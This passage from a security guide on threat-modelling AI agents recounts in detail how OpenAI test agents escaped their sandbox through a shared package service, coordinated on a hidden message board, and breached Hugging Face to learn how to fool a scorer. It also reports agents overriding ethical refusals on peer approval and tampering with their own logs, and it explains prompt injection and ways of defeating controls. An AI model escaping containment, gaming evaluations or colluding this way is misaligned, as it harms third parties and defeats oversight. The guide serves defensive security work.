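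This attack also depended on content distributed under a trusted name. A developer who checked only the extension's name and marketplace would have found nothing wrong. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some AI developers route outside integrations through directories of vetted tools. Such a directory helps keep out unknown suppliers, but its operators also have to protect the copies it delivers after vetting.

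The other two customers lost data in different ways. Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks, and the attacker used the supplier's valid credentials to read drivers' licence data there. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attacker accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of workspaces at Notion, which makes workplace software. Each customer needed its own threat model of Fireworks because each had given the supplier something different.

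### What a customer can see of a supplier's security

Much of what a supplier publishes concerns its procedures. Clari/Salesloft's trust page, for instance, lists yearly outside audits and penetration tests, a programme for reporting flaws, and cyber insurance. Customers can reasonably ask for these, but they cannot learn from them whether an intruder has already copied their token.

| What a customer can usually see | What it usually cannot see |
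|---|---|
| Which outside applications its staff have connected, and with what permissions | Where each supplier keeps the tokens |
| When someone uses a token on the customer's own accounts, and from where | Which of the supplier's staff, systems and subcontractors can read the tokens |
| Certificates and summaries of audits | Whether the supplier follows its procedures every day |
| Public notices of incidents | What the supplier suspects but has not announced |

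Cline's handling of a security report fell short of what its compliance claim suggested. Its trust page advertised compliance with SOC 2, a common standard for auditing a company's controls, and Khan remarked that one might therefore expect someone to monitor its security inbox. Khan's report went unanswered for more than five weeks.

A customer also has to track its suppliers' suppliers. Between February and May 2026, Clari/Salesloft announced three new subcontractors that would process data for services including Drift. A customer can use such notices to add companies to its map, but they rarely include what an intruder at a subcontractor could reach.

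Customers can learn more from their own records. Genuine Drift connections came only from a known set of internet addresses, so Salesloft told customers to investigate any successful connection from elsewhere. Customers could check for these without access to Drift's internal systems. But such evidence helps only if someone is watching for it. David reports that Uber's alerts never went off, even though the attacker was reading data in an environment Uber had built.

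### How responsibility for an agent's security is divided

The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility for agents' security among five groups. For the support agent, the division would look like this:

| Group | Main responsibility | For the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Defend against prompt injection and help others add safeguards | The company that supplies the language model |
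| Deployers | Isolate the agent, limit its permissions, check what goes in and out, and monitor it | The software company |
| Tool providers | Supply tools that others build into agents | The maker of the document search |
| Third parties | Detect, where they can, what an agent has authority to do | The ticket system and code host |
| Users | Decide what to use the agent for and what access to give it | The support staff |

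The Forum says that guidance should match the parts each group controls. This is sensible, since the support staff cannot retrain the model, and the model's developer has no way to find a password in the company's documents. But the Forum's list only defines tool providers and gives them no specific duties. The cases above suggest they should have at least two, which are to protect the credentials customers entrust to them and to tell customers promptly when someone may have stolen those credentials.

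People can also have these roles without knowing it. In the Vercel case, one employee was the user and granted the access. Context AI ran the agent, so nobody at Vercel had deployed it or had an obvious reason to review it. But Vercel controlled the Workspace settings that could have limited that access. A company therefore has some of a deployer's responsibility for any agent that can act through its accounts, even if it didn't buy the agent.

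According to Cursor's account, the incident began at Fireworks but also involved "data we stored and shared, credentials we issued, and systems we operate". Cursor could have broken the attack chain at any of these points without help from Fireworks.

The threat model should also name who can revoke each credential and record how that person will know when to do it. After the Drift theft, Salesloft could revoke the OAuth tokens it managed centrally, but customers who had connected Drift to other services with their own keys had to revoke those keys themselves. A customer who assumed Salesloft had revoked every credential could have left the attackers with a working key.

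### Recording an assumption that nobody can check

A threat model will always include some assumptions that the team cannot verify. The company that runs the support agent cannot inspect its code host's internal systems, but it relies on them every time it releases software. If the model didn't address whether the code host might be compromised, the team would in effect be assuming that it is safe. But the team can't treat every supplier as already compromised either, because the model would then contain too many attack paths for them to decide which to close first.

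The asset-centric method from Intel asks analysts to justify ruling out an attack on a component before it reaches them. The same discipline works for services that a company keeps using. The wording matters, because no event could clearly disprove "The code host is secure". A narrower statement gives the company something to watch for:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Only the company's staff can approve a code change |
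| Grounds | The company's own settings, and the code host's latest audit summary |
| What the company cannot check | Whether someone inside the code host's systems could approve a change |
| Consequence if it is false | An attacker's code could go through the normal release process into the live product |
| Warning sign | An approval that the named employee does not remember giving |
| Owner | The head of release engineering |
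| Next review | In three months, or as soon as the code host reports an incident |

As with detection, the company can calculate its attack graph twice, once with the assumption true and once with it false. If it is false, an attacker who controls the code host can reach the live product without needing either the old credential in the document or an unknown flaw in the build server, so revoking the credential would leave this route open. The comparison doesn't show how likely a breach at the code host is.

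The grounds for each assumption need a source and a date. On 20 August 2025, a company that used Drift without Salesforce could reasonably have recorded, citing Salesloft, that the theft did not affect it. Google's new advice made that entry out of date eight days later. If the entry named Salesloft's notice as its only support, anyone who read the advice would know which assumption to reopen and which tokens to revoke.

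## The July 2026 intrusion from OpenAI's test environment into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents taking a security test at OpenAI got onto the internet, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and copied private data and code. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. They got in through systems and accounts belonging to several companies and individuals.

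The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by AI agents, but Hugging Face did not know whose they were. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. They ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had reduced the models' cyber safeguards to measure their full capabilities, as AISI did in its tests.

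### From a package service to private code

The agents had no direct internet access, but OpenAI's shared package service, Artifactory, did. OpenAI's technical report gives most of the sequence that followed, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* adds details from Hugging Face's side:

| Date in July | Whose system | Kind of weakness | Access gained |
|---|---|---|---|
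| 8–9 | OpenAI's package service, which runs software from JFrog | Unknown flaw | The public internet |
| 9 | A customer's application on Modal, a cloud company | Missing login | A computer outside OpenAI that could run commands |
| 10 | Hugging Face users' accounts | 14 exposed credentials | The right to upload data as those users |
| 11, early morning | Hugging Face's data pipeline | Unknown flaw | Files on a worker, including live credentials |
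| 11, afternoon | Hugging Face's data pipeline | A second unknown flaw | The ability to run commands on workers |
| 11–12, overnight | Hugging Face's clusters | Broad permission | Administrative access |
| 12 | Hugging Face's private storage | A signing key within reach of the compromised systems | A private archive of test material |
| 12–13 | Hugging Face's internal network and code store | Stored credentials within reach of the compromised systems | Four private code repositories |

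A worker here is a program that processes uploaded datasets, and a cluster is a group of computers that one system manages.

The application on Modal was running CyberGym, a test related to ExploitGym. An agent looked there for solutions and found nothing useful, but took control of the customer's rented space. Modal confirmed that the agents had not compromised its own platform. The application was useful to the agents because it could run their commands and reach the rest of the internet. Anyone reviewing it would probably have asked instead what an intruder could steal from it, which was very little.

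The 14 credentials were in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. Regardless of who had exposed them, only Hugging Face both hosted the dataset and could cancel the credentials. For the next step, the agents needed only the right to upload a dataset, which any registered user has. Hugging Face's pipeline then opened the uploaded dataset with its own, much greater rights.

Inside the clusters, an agent's access depended on which identity it used. One agent tried a worker's temporary credentials and could read only that worker's own details, because the cluster refused its wider requests. Another used a different worker credential to read the key of a shared account that managed access to the clusters. According to noze, this account had full administrative rights because someone had set it up incorrectly. In an identity graph, this would be a "can read the key of" arrow from an ordinary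 worker to an administrator, a path that the tight limits on the temporary credentials did not block.

The clusters also held keys to Hugging Face's internal network and its code. noze reports that the network key gave the agents a route to 181 devices. The agents downloaded four private repositories, changed one of them, and proposed a code change that set off an automated job. The change never became part of a release, and Hugging Face found that its published packages were clean.

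The damage to customers was small. Hugging Face's summary, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), lists five datasets as the only customer content the agents accessed. All five appeared to be connected with ExploitGym or CyberGym. The agents had access to much more than they took, so another intruder could have done more damage by the same route.

### Actions, agents and hours

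Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions. noze gives the number for each day:

| Date in July | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's test environment and setting up outside it |
| 10 | 1,135 | Looking for a way in |
| 11 | 7,677 | Entering the pipeline and clusters |
| 12 | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network and code store |
| 13 | 1,130 | Copying data and trying to keep access |

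About 44% of the actions took place on 11 July. An agent first read files from a worker at 04:38 UTC that day, and within half an hour the other agents had access to live credentials from Hugging Face. The agents first ran a command on a worker at 16:07 UTC. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrative access across several clusters. They ran commands on 41 workers in total.

The recovered actions are only part of the activity. Hugging Face reconstructed them mainly from logs the agents had left on the application at Modal, which it compared with its own records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, give a fuller count of the agents in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents.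 Roughly 1,200 of them, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate, shared credentials, techniques and requests through an improvised message board on the package service. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

This pooling matters more for threat modelling than the raw numbers. Each agent's working environment started from scratch, and many agents ran out of time or broke their own runs, but the group kept what they had found. One agent found the users' credentials and the first flaw in the data pipeline, and a different agent was the first to run commands there. An attack graph for such a group should start from everything its members can reach together. Treating each agent as a separate intruder who begins with nothing would make the later steps look much less likely than they were.

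It is unclear how far the attack would have gone. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including all those that had done the most to coordinate the attack. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but think an outside process probably stopped them. Activity was already much lower when Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July.

### The 198 unsolved tasks

Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were therefore more than 40 times as likely to discuss one of these tasks as one that a model had already answered correctly.

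Many of these tasks may have no solution. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate from ExploitGym's developers that 30–40% of the tasks cannot be solved using the flaw the agent has to use. That is more than the 22% that OpenAI's models had never solved, probably because OpenAI's version of the test accepted any correct answer, however the agent got it.

An agent with an impossible task and a large computing budget had plenty of time to look for other ways to pass. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and found that agents became more likely to join the message board as they spent more effort on a task. In training, the model had also sometimes earned rewards for getting round a task's intended limits. Its instructions in ExploitGym told it to use only the flaw it had been given.

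Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a scorer worked, in the hope of fooling it. The agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that this scorer would check how they had got an answer as well as whether it was correct. Both companies thought at first that the agents had broken in to steal solutions, but within hours of starting the message board, agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answer for any task.

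OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check. The agents could have submitted their answers on the first day and passed, and the attack did not improve their scores.

A threat model for Hugging Face that began with a list of likely attackers and their aims would probably not have included this intrusion. The agents were looking for clues about a scorer that another company ran, and they were wrong about how it worked. An analyst would not have needed to guess that motive if they had started with what an outsider could upload and asked what the pipeline would do with it.

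Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. Some refused to join, and one called it "clearly unethical". But more than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been using the message board for some hours took part. One agent stopped because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Within six minutes, another agent told it to go ahead, and it treated this as authorisation. Under Schneider's rule that an agent should trust another agent's messages no more than the worst input the sender has read, it would have rejected that approval.

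### Warnings and fixes before the intrusion

OpenAI had several chances to notice the path before anyone used it against Hugging Face:

| Date | What OpenAI found | What it did | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The information did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident | Both problems |
| 27 June | A scan of the internal network, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop | Agents with administrative control of the package service |
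| 5–6 July | Signs that someone had taken over the package service as an administrator | Rebuilt the service, withdrew a shared credential and blocked the known route | A service that agents could reach and that could reach the internet |

Responders to the June alert worked out that agents were leaving messages in the package service and using it to move through the network. They had therefore found both how the agents cooperated and the system they would later use to get out. But the run continued until the agents' activity overloaded the service on 4 July, and OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

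The July fixes closed the route they were meant to close, and a check of that route alone would have found no problem. Agents had gained administrative control by combining a credential shared by many test runs with a previously unknown flaw in the package service. OpenAI withdrew the credential, blocked the flawed part of the service and reported the flaw to JFrog. Three attempts to reach the internet on 6 July failed.

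OpenAI restarted its security tests on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, an agent reached a public website through another flaw in the same service.

On an attack graph, the July fixes removed one of the arrows between the agents and the internet, but the package service stayed connected to both. The service was a choke point on the route to Hugging Face, and the useful question on 5 July was what an agent could reach if the service had another unknown flaw. OpenAI later removed the service from the test environment.

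Rebuilding the service also erased the agents' messages, but the model kept what it had learned in training. The research model had trained during the weeks when agents could use the earlier message board and reach the internet. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during that training, and thinks this made the model more likely to try it in the test. In July, the agents started a new message board in a different part of the service. A threat model that listed only machines, accounts and software would have left out this learned behaviour, so the rebuilt service would have looked clean.

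On 26 May, agents in an unrelated run had already used six exposed Hugging Face credentials to write to Hugging Face and set up a program there that relayed their internet traffic. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. But two of the main elements of the July attack, exposed Hugging Face credentials and a package service that let agents out of the test environment, had both appeared that day, more than six weeks earlier.

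In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the security specialist Jake Williams called OpenAI's failure to detect later attacks on the package service "nothing short of negligence", because the company already knew that agents were targeting it. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals. Stopping the run on 27 June would not by itself have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since the agents responsible started later, but it might have led someone to examine the service's connections before the tests resumed.

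Hugging Face had a similar problem during the attack, when nothing combined the alerts from its security tools, according to noze. Rob T. Lee, who helped write an industry post-mortem, explains for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, that each of the agents' early probes fell below the threshold for escalation. Ranking alerts one at a time therefore has the same weakness as ranking flaws by severity score.

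The two companies also investigated separately for several days. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July, an alert about unusual use of the package service's accounts led OpenAI to its agents. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. These credentials connected the two investigations, because Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package service.

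### What OpenAI, Hugging Face and the investigators concluded

OpenAI's main conclusion for threat modelling is that companies should stop assuming a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction, moves in a straight line, or is limited to what a few people can keep track of. Agents can continue from one task to the next, share discoveries, and combine flaws, credentials and permissions into an attack path. OpenAI expects criminals and other attackers to use groups of agents deliberately, and with more skill than its own agents showed.

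It also concludes that no single control can be relied on, so each security goal needs several controls that fail independently. The attack chain supports this, because OpenAI's main barrier against the internet and the service that bypassed it were parts of the same setup. Once the service failed, the agents could reach the internet through it.

Hugging Face concluded that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". Its technical timeline, quoted at length in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, lists the weaknesses as unsafe processing of datasets, exposed information about its cloud systems, overly broad access and long-lived credentials. It calls them familiar and says that a capable person could have found and used them. The agents tried far more paths than a person would have, including thousands that failed.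 A shared account with too many rights does no harm until somebody finds it, and agents make that more likely to happen soon.

The failed attempts made the investigation harder too, because they hid the successful path. The agents had also encoded much of their traffic. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the credentials that the fuller analysis later recovered. If Hugging Face had replaced only those, most of the stolen credentials would still have worked.

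Hugging Face used AI for this analysis and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. The first models it tried refused to help because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator's copy of an attack from a real one. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own computers. It now advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need one. Running the model in-house also keeps stolen credentials from going to another outside supplier during the investigation.

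Wijk and colleagues were most struck by how much the agents achieved as a group. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others. The investigators believe the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, however long it worked. Defenders therefore cannot estimate what such a group can do by testing one agent at a time.

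Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Letting the agents report an impossible task and stop would probably also have helped, because most of those on the message board would have had much less reason to look for a way out. METR also wants AI companies to log such behaviour systematically and investigate the worst cases in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. With such a log, the people who rebuilt the package service in July would have seen the observations from late May.

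### How much was new

OpenAI calls the agents' abilities "a critical shift in the security landscape". SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* takes nearly the opposite view. It calls the techniques "mundane" and argues that only the attack's speed and lack of human direction were new. It also argues that the useful lessons are old ones: companies should isolate anything that runs code, give software accounts only the rights they need, and replace credentials often.

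The chain gives this sceptical view a good deal of support. Five of the eight links in the table above were a missing login, a broad permission, or credentials left within reach. A company can look for all of these today without knowing anything about AI. The cluster refused the worker's credential, which shows that narrow permissions do stop agents when a company applies them everywhere.

The other three links are harder to call mundane, because the agents had to find flaws that neither JFrog nor Hugging Face knew about. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes that JFrog's next release credited OpenAI staff with finding eight flaws, although OpenAI's models found some of these in a review after the incident. People can find such flaws too, but few attackers can find several in different companies' software within a few days.

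The Internet Storm Center also pointed out that the strongest models solved only about 10–20% of the tasks in tests like ExploitGym. That figure is for a single model with limited attempts. Across many attempts, OpenAI's models had together solved 700 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (78%) at least once. OpenAI's scoring was more lenient, but the 78% figure better reflects the position of an attacker with many agents.

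Panellists at a SANS Institute discussion on 28 July disagreed about how much the incident changed. According to the institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, Joshua Wright found no new techniques and thought the agents fell well short of the best human attackers. The agents mixed clever moves with baffling ones, such as repeating the same action over and over. Rich Mogull thought the way the agents attacked as a swarm was new.

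Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the incident a failure of testing and containment, and the record of missed warnings supports this. But his statement that the model "did what it was told" conflicts with what the investigators published a month later. The agents' instructions ruled out the methods they used, and many of them wrote this in their reasoning before continuing. Better instructions alone may therefore not be enough for a company that deploys agents.

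The two sides mostly disagree about emphasis. A company that accepted everything OpenAI says about the attacker would still begin with the defences that the Internet Storm Center recommends, but it should put them in place faster. noze describes the faulty setting behind the shared administrator account as years old. The agents found and used that account less than eight hours after they became able to run commands on a worker.

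OpenAI's claim that the agents "successfully attack hardened production environments" goes further than its evidence. The weaknesses Hugging Face listed, including broad access and long-lived credentials, are not those of a hardened system. In Irregular's later tests, GPT-6 Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. The incident is strong evidence of what agents can do against ordinary security, which is what most companies have.

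### Unusual agents and interested witnesses

The agents differed from those that companies typically use. About 95% ran on the research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and all ran with reduced safeguards. In a test that OpenAI designed afterwards, adding ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them. This result is reassuring for a company whose support agent runs on a normal commercial product, but less so about attackers, who can choose open-weight models and remove any safeguards they have.

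Most of what is known about the incident also comes from the companies involved. In July, the Internet Storm Center warned that such announcements can also serve as marketing because they show what a model can do, and it advised readers to be sceptical until someone else had confirmed the claims. Much of that confirmation now exists. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from separate records, and the two companies' evidence led to the same credentials.

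Their accounts still differ in places. Hugging Face's timeline shows an agent running commands on the Modal application from 04:01 on 9 July, while OpenAI puts the first command at 08:30. OpenAI counts 14 working credentials for Hugging Face, while Wijk and colleagues mention two. These differences don't change the order of steps in the chain, but they are a reason not to base an argument on exact times.

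METR and Redwood's investigation is the closest thing to an outside account. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing. OpenAI chose the period and could remove any non-public information from the report. One reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, argued that a report written on these terms was not independent "in any sense".

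That goes too far, because the report corrected the companies' first explanation of the motive and described conduct that reflects badly on OpenAI. The investigators also openly stated the terms and a problem the commenter did not raise. They had too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, and agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They found that the model made mistakes and tended to describe the agents' behaviour too charitably. Some agents had also tampered with the records of their own actions, although the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

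The investigation did not cover OpenAI's security or its response, so what is known about the missed warnings between May and July comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Much of its account is an admission of mistakes, which a company has little reason to invent, but outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI left out other warnings.

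## How a traced path is tested and broken

OpenAI closed one route out of its test environment in July 2026, and agents found another within two days. Besides repairing a single step, a company therefore has to confirm that the attack path is real, decide where to cut it, and check whether another route leads to the same target.

### Confirming that the path works

An attack path in a diagram may depend on a permission that an administrator withdrew last month or a password that no longer works. Testing the steps separately is usually safer than running the whole attack. The support agent's company could put a harmless marker in an internal document, then send a test ticket to see whether the agent reveals it. It could also check whether the old credential still works, without using it to change anything.

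A successful test proves that a step is possible, but a failed test is much weaker evidence that it is impossible, particularly if the step depends on how the model responds to text. Testing on a copy of the system, as Khan did with Cline's issue-sorting agent, avoids harm but helps only if the copy matches the original. A copy of the support agent that searched only a few sample documents would never find the old credential. The company may not have permission to test steps that run through suppliers' systems, in which case it has to record them as assumptions.

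### What each cut removes

The usual defences change the attack graph in different ways:

| Cut | Effect on the graph | In the support agent's company | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | Removes arrows | The agent can search only documents that customers may see | Any key in one of those documents |
| Short-lived credentials | Makes an arrow work only briefly | An old copy of the deployment role's key is useless | Theft of a new key from the build server |
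| Separated environments | Removes arrows between groups of systems | Tests run on a server with no release credentials | Any service that both environments use |
| Human approval | Adds a condition to an arrow | An engineer must approve each release | Mistaken approvals |
| Dropping a capability from a session | Stops one session from joining certain steps | The session that reads tickets cannot propose code changes | Text that passes to another session |

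Narrower permissions are the most dependable of these defences because ordinary software can enforce them whatever the model outputs. Willison advises giving coding agents only credentials for accounts outside the live product, with strict spending limits, so that a thief gains little. Sophos describes a tool that keeps credentials out of the agent's memory, although it suits agents on developers' own computers better than those that run remotely for long periods.

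Separated environments are only as secure as whatever connects them. The technology news site The Stack notes that the weak point in July was the shared package service, not the design of OpenAI's sandboxes, the isolated computers where agents run code. The isolation itself can also fail. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) reports that an OpenAI model escaped a virtual machine, a simulated computer, three times in a test by the security company Trail of Bits, the last time after a full software update.

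The support agent's company should start by revoking the old credential, which takes almost no effort and completely closes the easiest route. Moving the tests to a server without release credentials would block the other route, unless an attacker could use a single unknown flaw to take over both servers.

### How often people refuse a dangerous request

Human approval breaks an attack path less reliably than it appears to on a diagram, because people often approve things they shouldn't. Willison reports on a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, with 1,053 paid developers who did not know what it was testing. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the agent's ordinary permission requests. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it.

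Anthropic says its coding agent's auto mode, which replaces most requests for human approval with automatic checks, would have blocked 89% of the dangerous actions. If people and auto mode failed independently, using both would reduce the share of dangerous actions missed only from 11% to about 9.5%.

Anthropic sells auto mode, so it has an interest in the comparison. The people in the study were approving requests throughout a session, and an engineer who approves one release a week might be more careful. Even so, the result is a good reason to ask for approval only at a few important steps and rely on fixed limits for the rest.

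### The lethal trifecta

Some attacks need an agent to have several capabilities at once, so removing one capability prevents them. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to text that an attacker could have written
- a way to send data outside

An agent with all three can read the attacker's instructions, collect the data and send it out. Users who connect tools from different suppliers can create this combination without noticing. Each supplier may have secured its own tool, but none controls the combination. A single tool can also provide all three. GitHub's MCP server could read reports that anyone had filed, open private code and propose changes in public.

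Willison considers a filter that catches 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security. Removing an agent's ability to send data out is usually the easiest way to break the attack path, since most useful agents need private data and outside text. OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT takes this approach by limiting outgoing requests. It does not stop an injection from reaching the model or making an answer wrong. Willison likes it because the limits don't depend on a model's judgement, but he says its existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings do not protect robustly against determined attackers.

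Closing every way out is harder than it sounds. Researchers found gaps in three products that already restricted outgoing data:

| Product | Weakness | Whose system | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentforce | The list of permitted destinations included an expired web domain that anyone could register | Salesforce's | Details of sales contacts |
| Claude Cowork | The list included a service where the attacker could also have an account | Anthropic's | Files that the agent could read |
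| Copilot Cowork | The agent could email its own user without approval, and the displayed message could contact outside sites | Microsoft's | Links for downloading the user's files |

A designer should ask who controls each permitted destination and who else can use it. Both answers can change after the company approves the list of destinations.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same idea into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

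| Property | In an email assistant | In the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| A. It processes untrustworthy input | Emails from strangers | Customers' tickets |
| B. It can access sensitive systems or private data | The user's inbox | Internal documents |
| C. It can change things or communicate outside | Sending mail | Replies and proposed code changes |

Property C in Meta's rule is broader than Willison's third capability because it covers making changes as well as sending data out. It therefore applies to a hijacked agent that deletes records, even if the agent sends no data out.

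The email assistant could drop property A by reading only mail from trusted senders, or B by working with test data instead of a real inbox. It could restrict C by sending mail only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft. Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. It may have read an injection by then, but it can't send out what it finds in those systems.

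Meta requires human approval or another reliable check if a task needs all three properties at once. Given Anthropic's results, approval may be the weakest part of the rule. Meta itself warns that a user may confirm a warning without thinking.

The support agent has all three properties. Limiting its search to documents that customers may see would remove property B and close the route through the old credential. But the agent could still read a hostile ticket and propose a code change, so the route through the build server would remain. Whether the agent would still have all three properties depends on whether the company counts the code host as a sensitive system.

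Listed permissions are a poor basis for that decision, as Cline's issue-sorting agent shows. Its permissions covered only an open-source project, so judged by those alone it had A and C but not B. However, it could reach Cline's publishing credentials through the shared cache. Property B should therefore include everything the agent can reach through other systems.

Both rules also apply to one session at a time. If a session that reads tickets writes a summary for another session with access to the live product, the summary can contain an injected instruction. Each session may satisfy the rule even though the two together have all three properties. The company should treat the summary as untrustworthy input too, which would give the second session property A.

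Neither rule was meant for an agent that goes beyond its task without injection, as OpenAI's agents did when they looked for a way out. Meta lists agents' mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems its rule does not solve. Both rules are still useful early in a design because a team can apply them before it has an attack graph.

### Controls that fail together

A company that doesn't trust a single control can add a second, but how much this helps depends on whether the two fail for the same reasons. Suppose two controls each miss 5% of attacks. If their failures are independent, both miss

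0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25% of attacks.

Now suppose that 3 of each control's 5 percentage points come from a part they share, such as the same language model. Whenever that part fails, both controls miss the attack. In the other 97% of cases, each control misses the attack with a chance of 0.02 ÷ 0.97, so the total is

0.03 + 0.97 × (0.02 ÷ 0.97)² ≈ 0.0304, or about 3%.

Out of 10,000 attacks, about 304 get past both controls instead of 25. A third control with the same shared part would still let about 300 through. A third control that also missed 5% but shared nothing with the others would cut the number to about 15.

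Prevention and detection can depend on the same component too. In July, agents also attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors in OpenAI's monitoring tool. An intruder who got past the preventive controls therefore had access to part of the detection system. OpenAI still received an alert on 19 July, so detection worked that day.

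OpenAI now recommends overlapping, independent controls for prevention, detection and response, plus protection for the controls themselves. An attack graph can help with this if it includes the accounts and services that can change each control. If one administrator's account can alter the firewall and disable the alarm, the graph will show arrows from that account to both. The company should count them as one control against anyone who takes over the account.

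### OpenAI's defences since July

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, announced stronger safeguards for its research. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI redrew its network boundaries so that compromising one workload, a job running on its computers, could not by itself give access to the internet or internal networks. OpenAI's technical report added a longer plan eight days later:

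| Change | Effect on a path like July's |
|---|---|
| High-risk workloads may not reach the internet directly or through another system | Forbids the whole route, including steps through shared services |
| Separate network limits on the sandbox and on the wider group of computers | An agent has to get past both |
| Technical controls on who can change network boundaries | A compromised service should not be able to open a new way out |
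| Isolation, restriction or replacement of supporting services | Removes or weakens the connection that agents used |
| Monitoring of models' reasoning and actions | Leaves the route in place but gives staff a chance to interrupt it |

The first change covers the indirect routes that the old restriction missed. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging a problem, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't confirm a false alarm within another 30. A one-hour response would have been fast enough to interrupt the July attack before agents gained administrative access to Hugging Face's clusters, but too slow to keep the first stolen credentials off the message board, where they appeared 26 minutes after the theft.

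OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is weak evidence because OpenAI improved the monitoring using lessons from the incident. A better test came later, on 20 September, when a research model gained internet access it should not have had. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

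Detection therefore worked, but prevention and response did not. OpenAI has since described, in *Control Room*, a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself goes down, so a fault would interrupt research instead of leaving a model running with no way to stop it.

In October, OpenAI stopped giving its most advanced models internet access during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. This restricts access more completely than a list of approved destinations, but the models have to train in an offline imitation of the world. The support agent's company couldn't do the same, because the agent has to answer customers.

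### Testing what must always hold

A test of a repaired path shows only that this path no longer works. To cover other routes, the company can test an invariant, a property that must hold whatever route an attacker takes. "No test workload can reach the internet" is one example. If E(w) is the effective access of workload w, the invariant is

internet ∉ E(w) for every test workload w.

After OpenAI rebuilt its package service, three attempts to reach the internet failed. Those failures were consistent with this invariant but did not prove it, since a later attempt succeeded. A better test would have given an agent the goal of reaching the internet by any means and let it look for a route.

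The company has to repeat such tests because an invariant can stop holding without anyone making an obvious mistake. OpenAI points out that seemingly unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can combine to create a gap. It recommends that companies continuously use their own AI agents as a red team, which attacks a system with permission to find its weaknesses. OpenAI plans to look for weaknesses across its software components, supporting services and settings, rather than only testing individual systems or controls.

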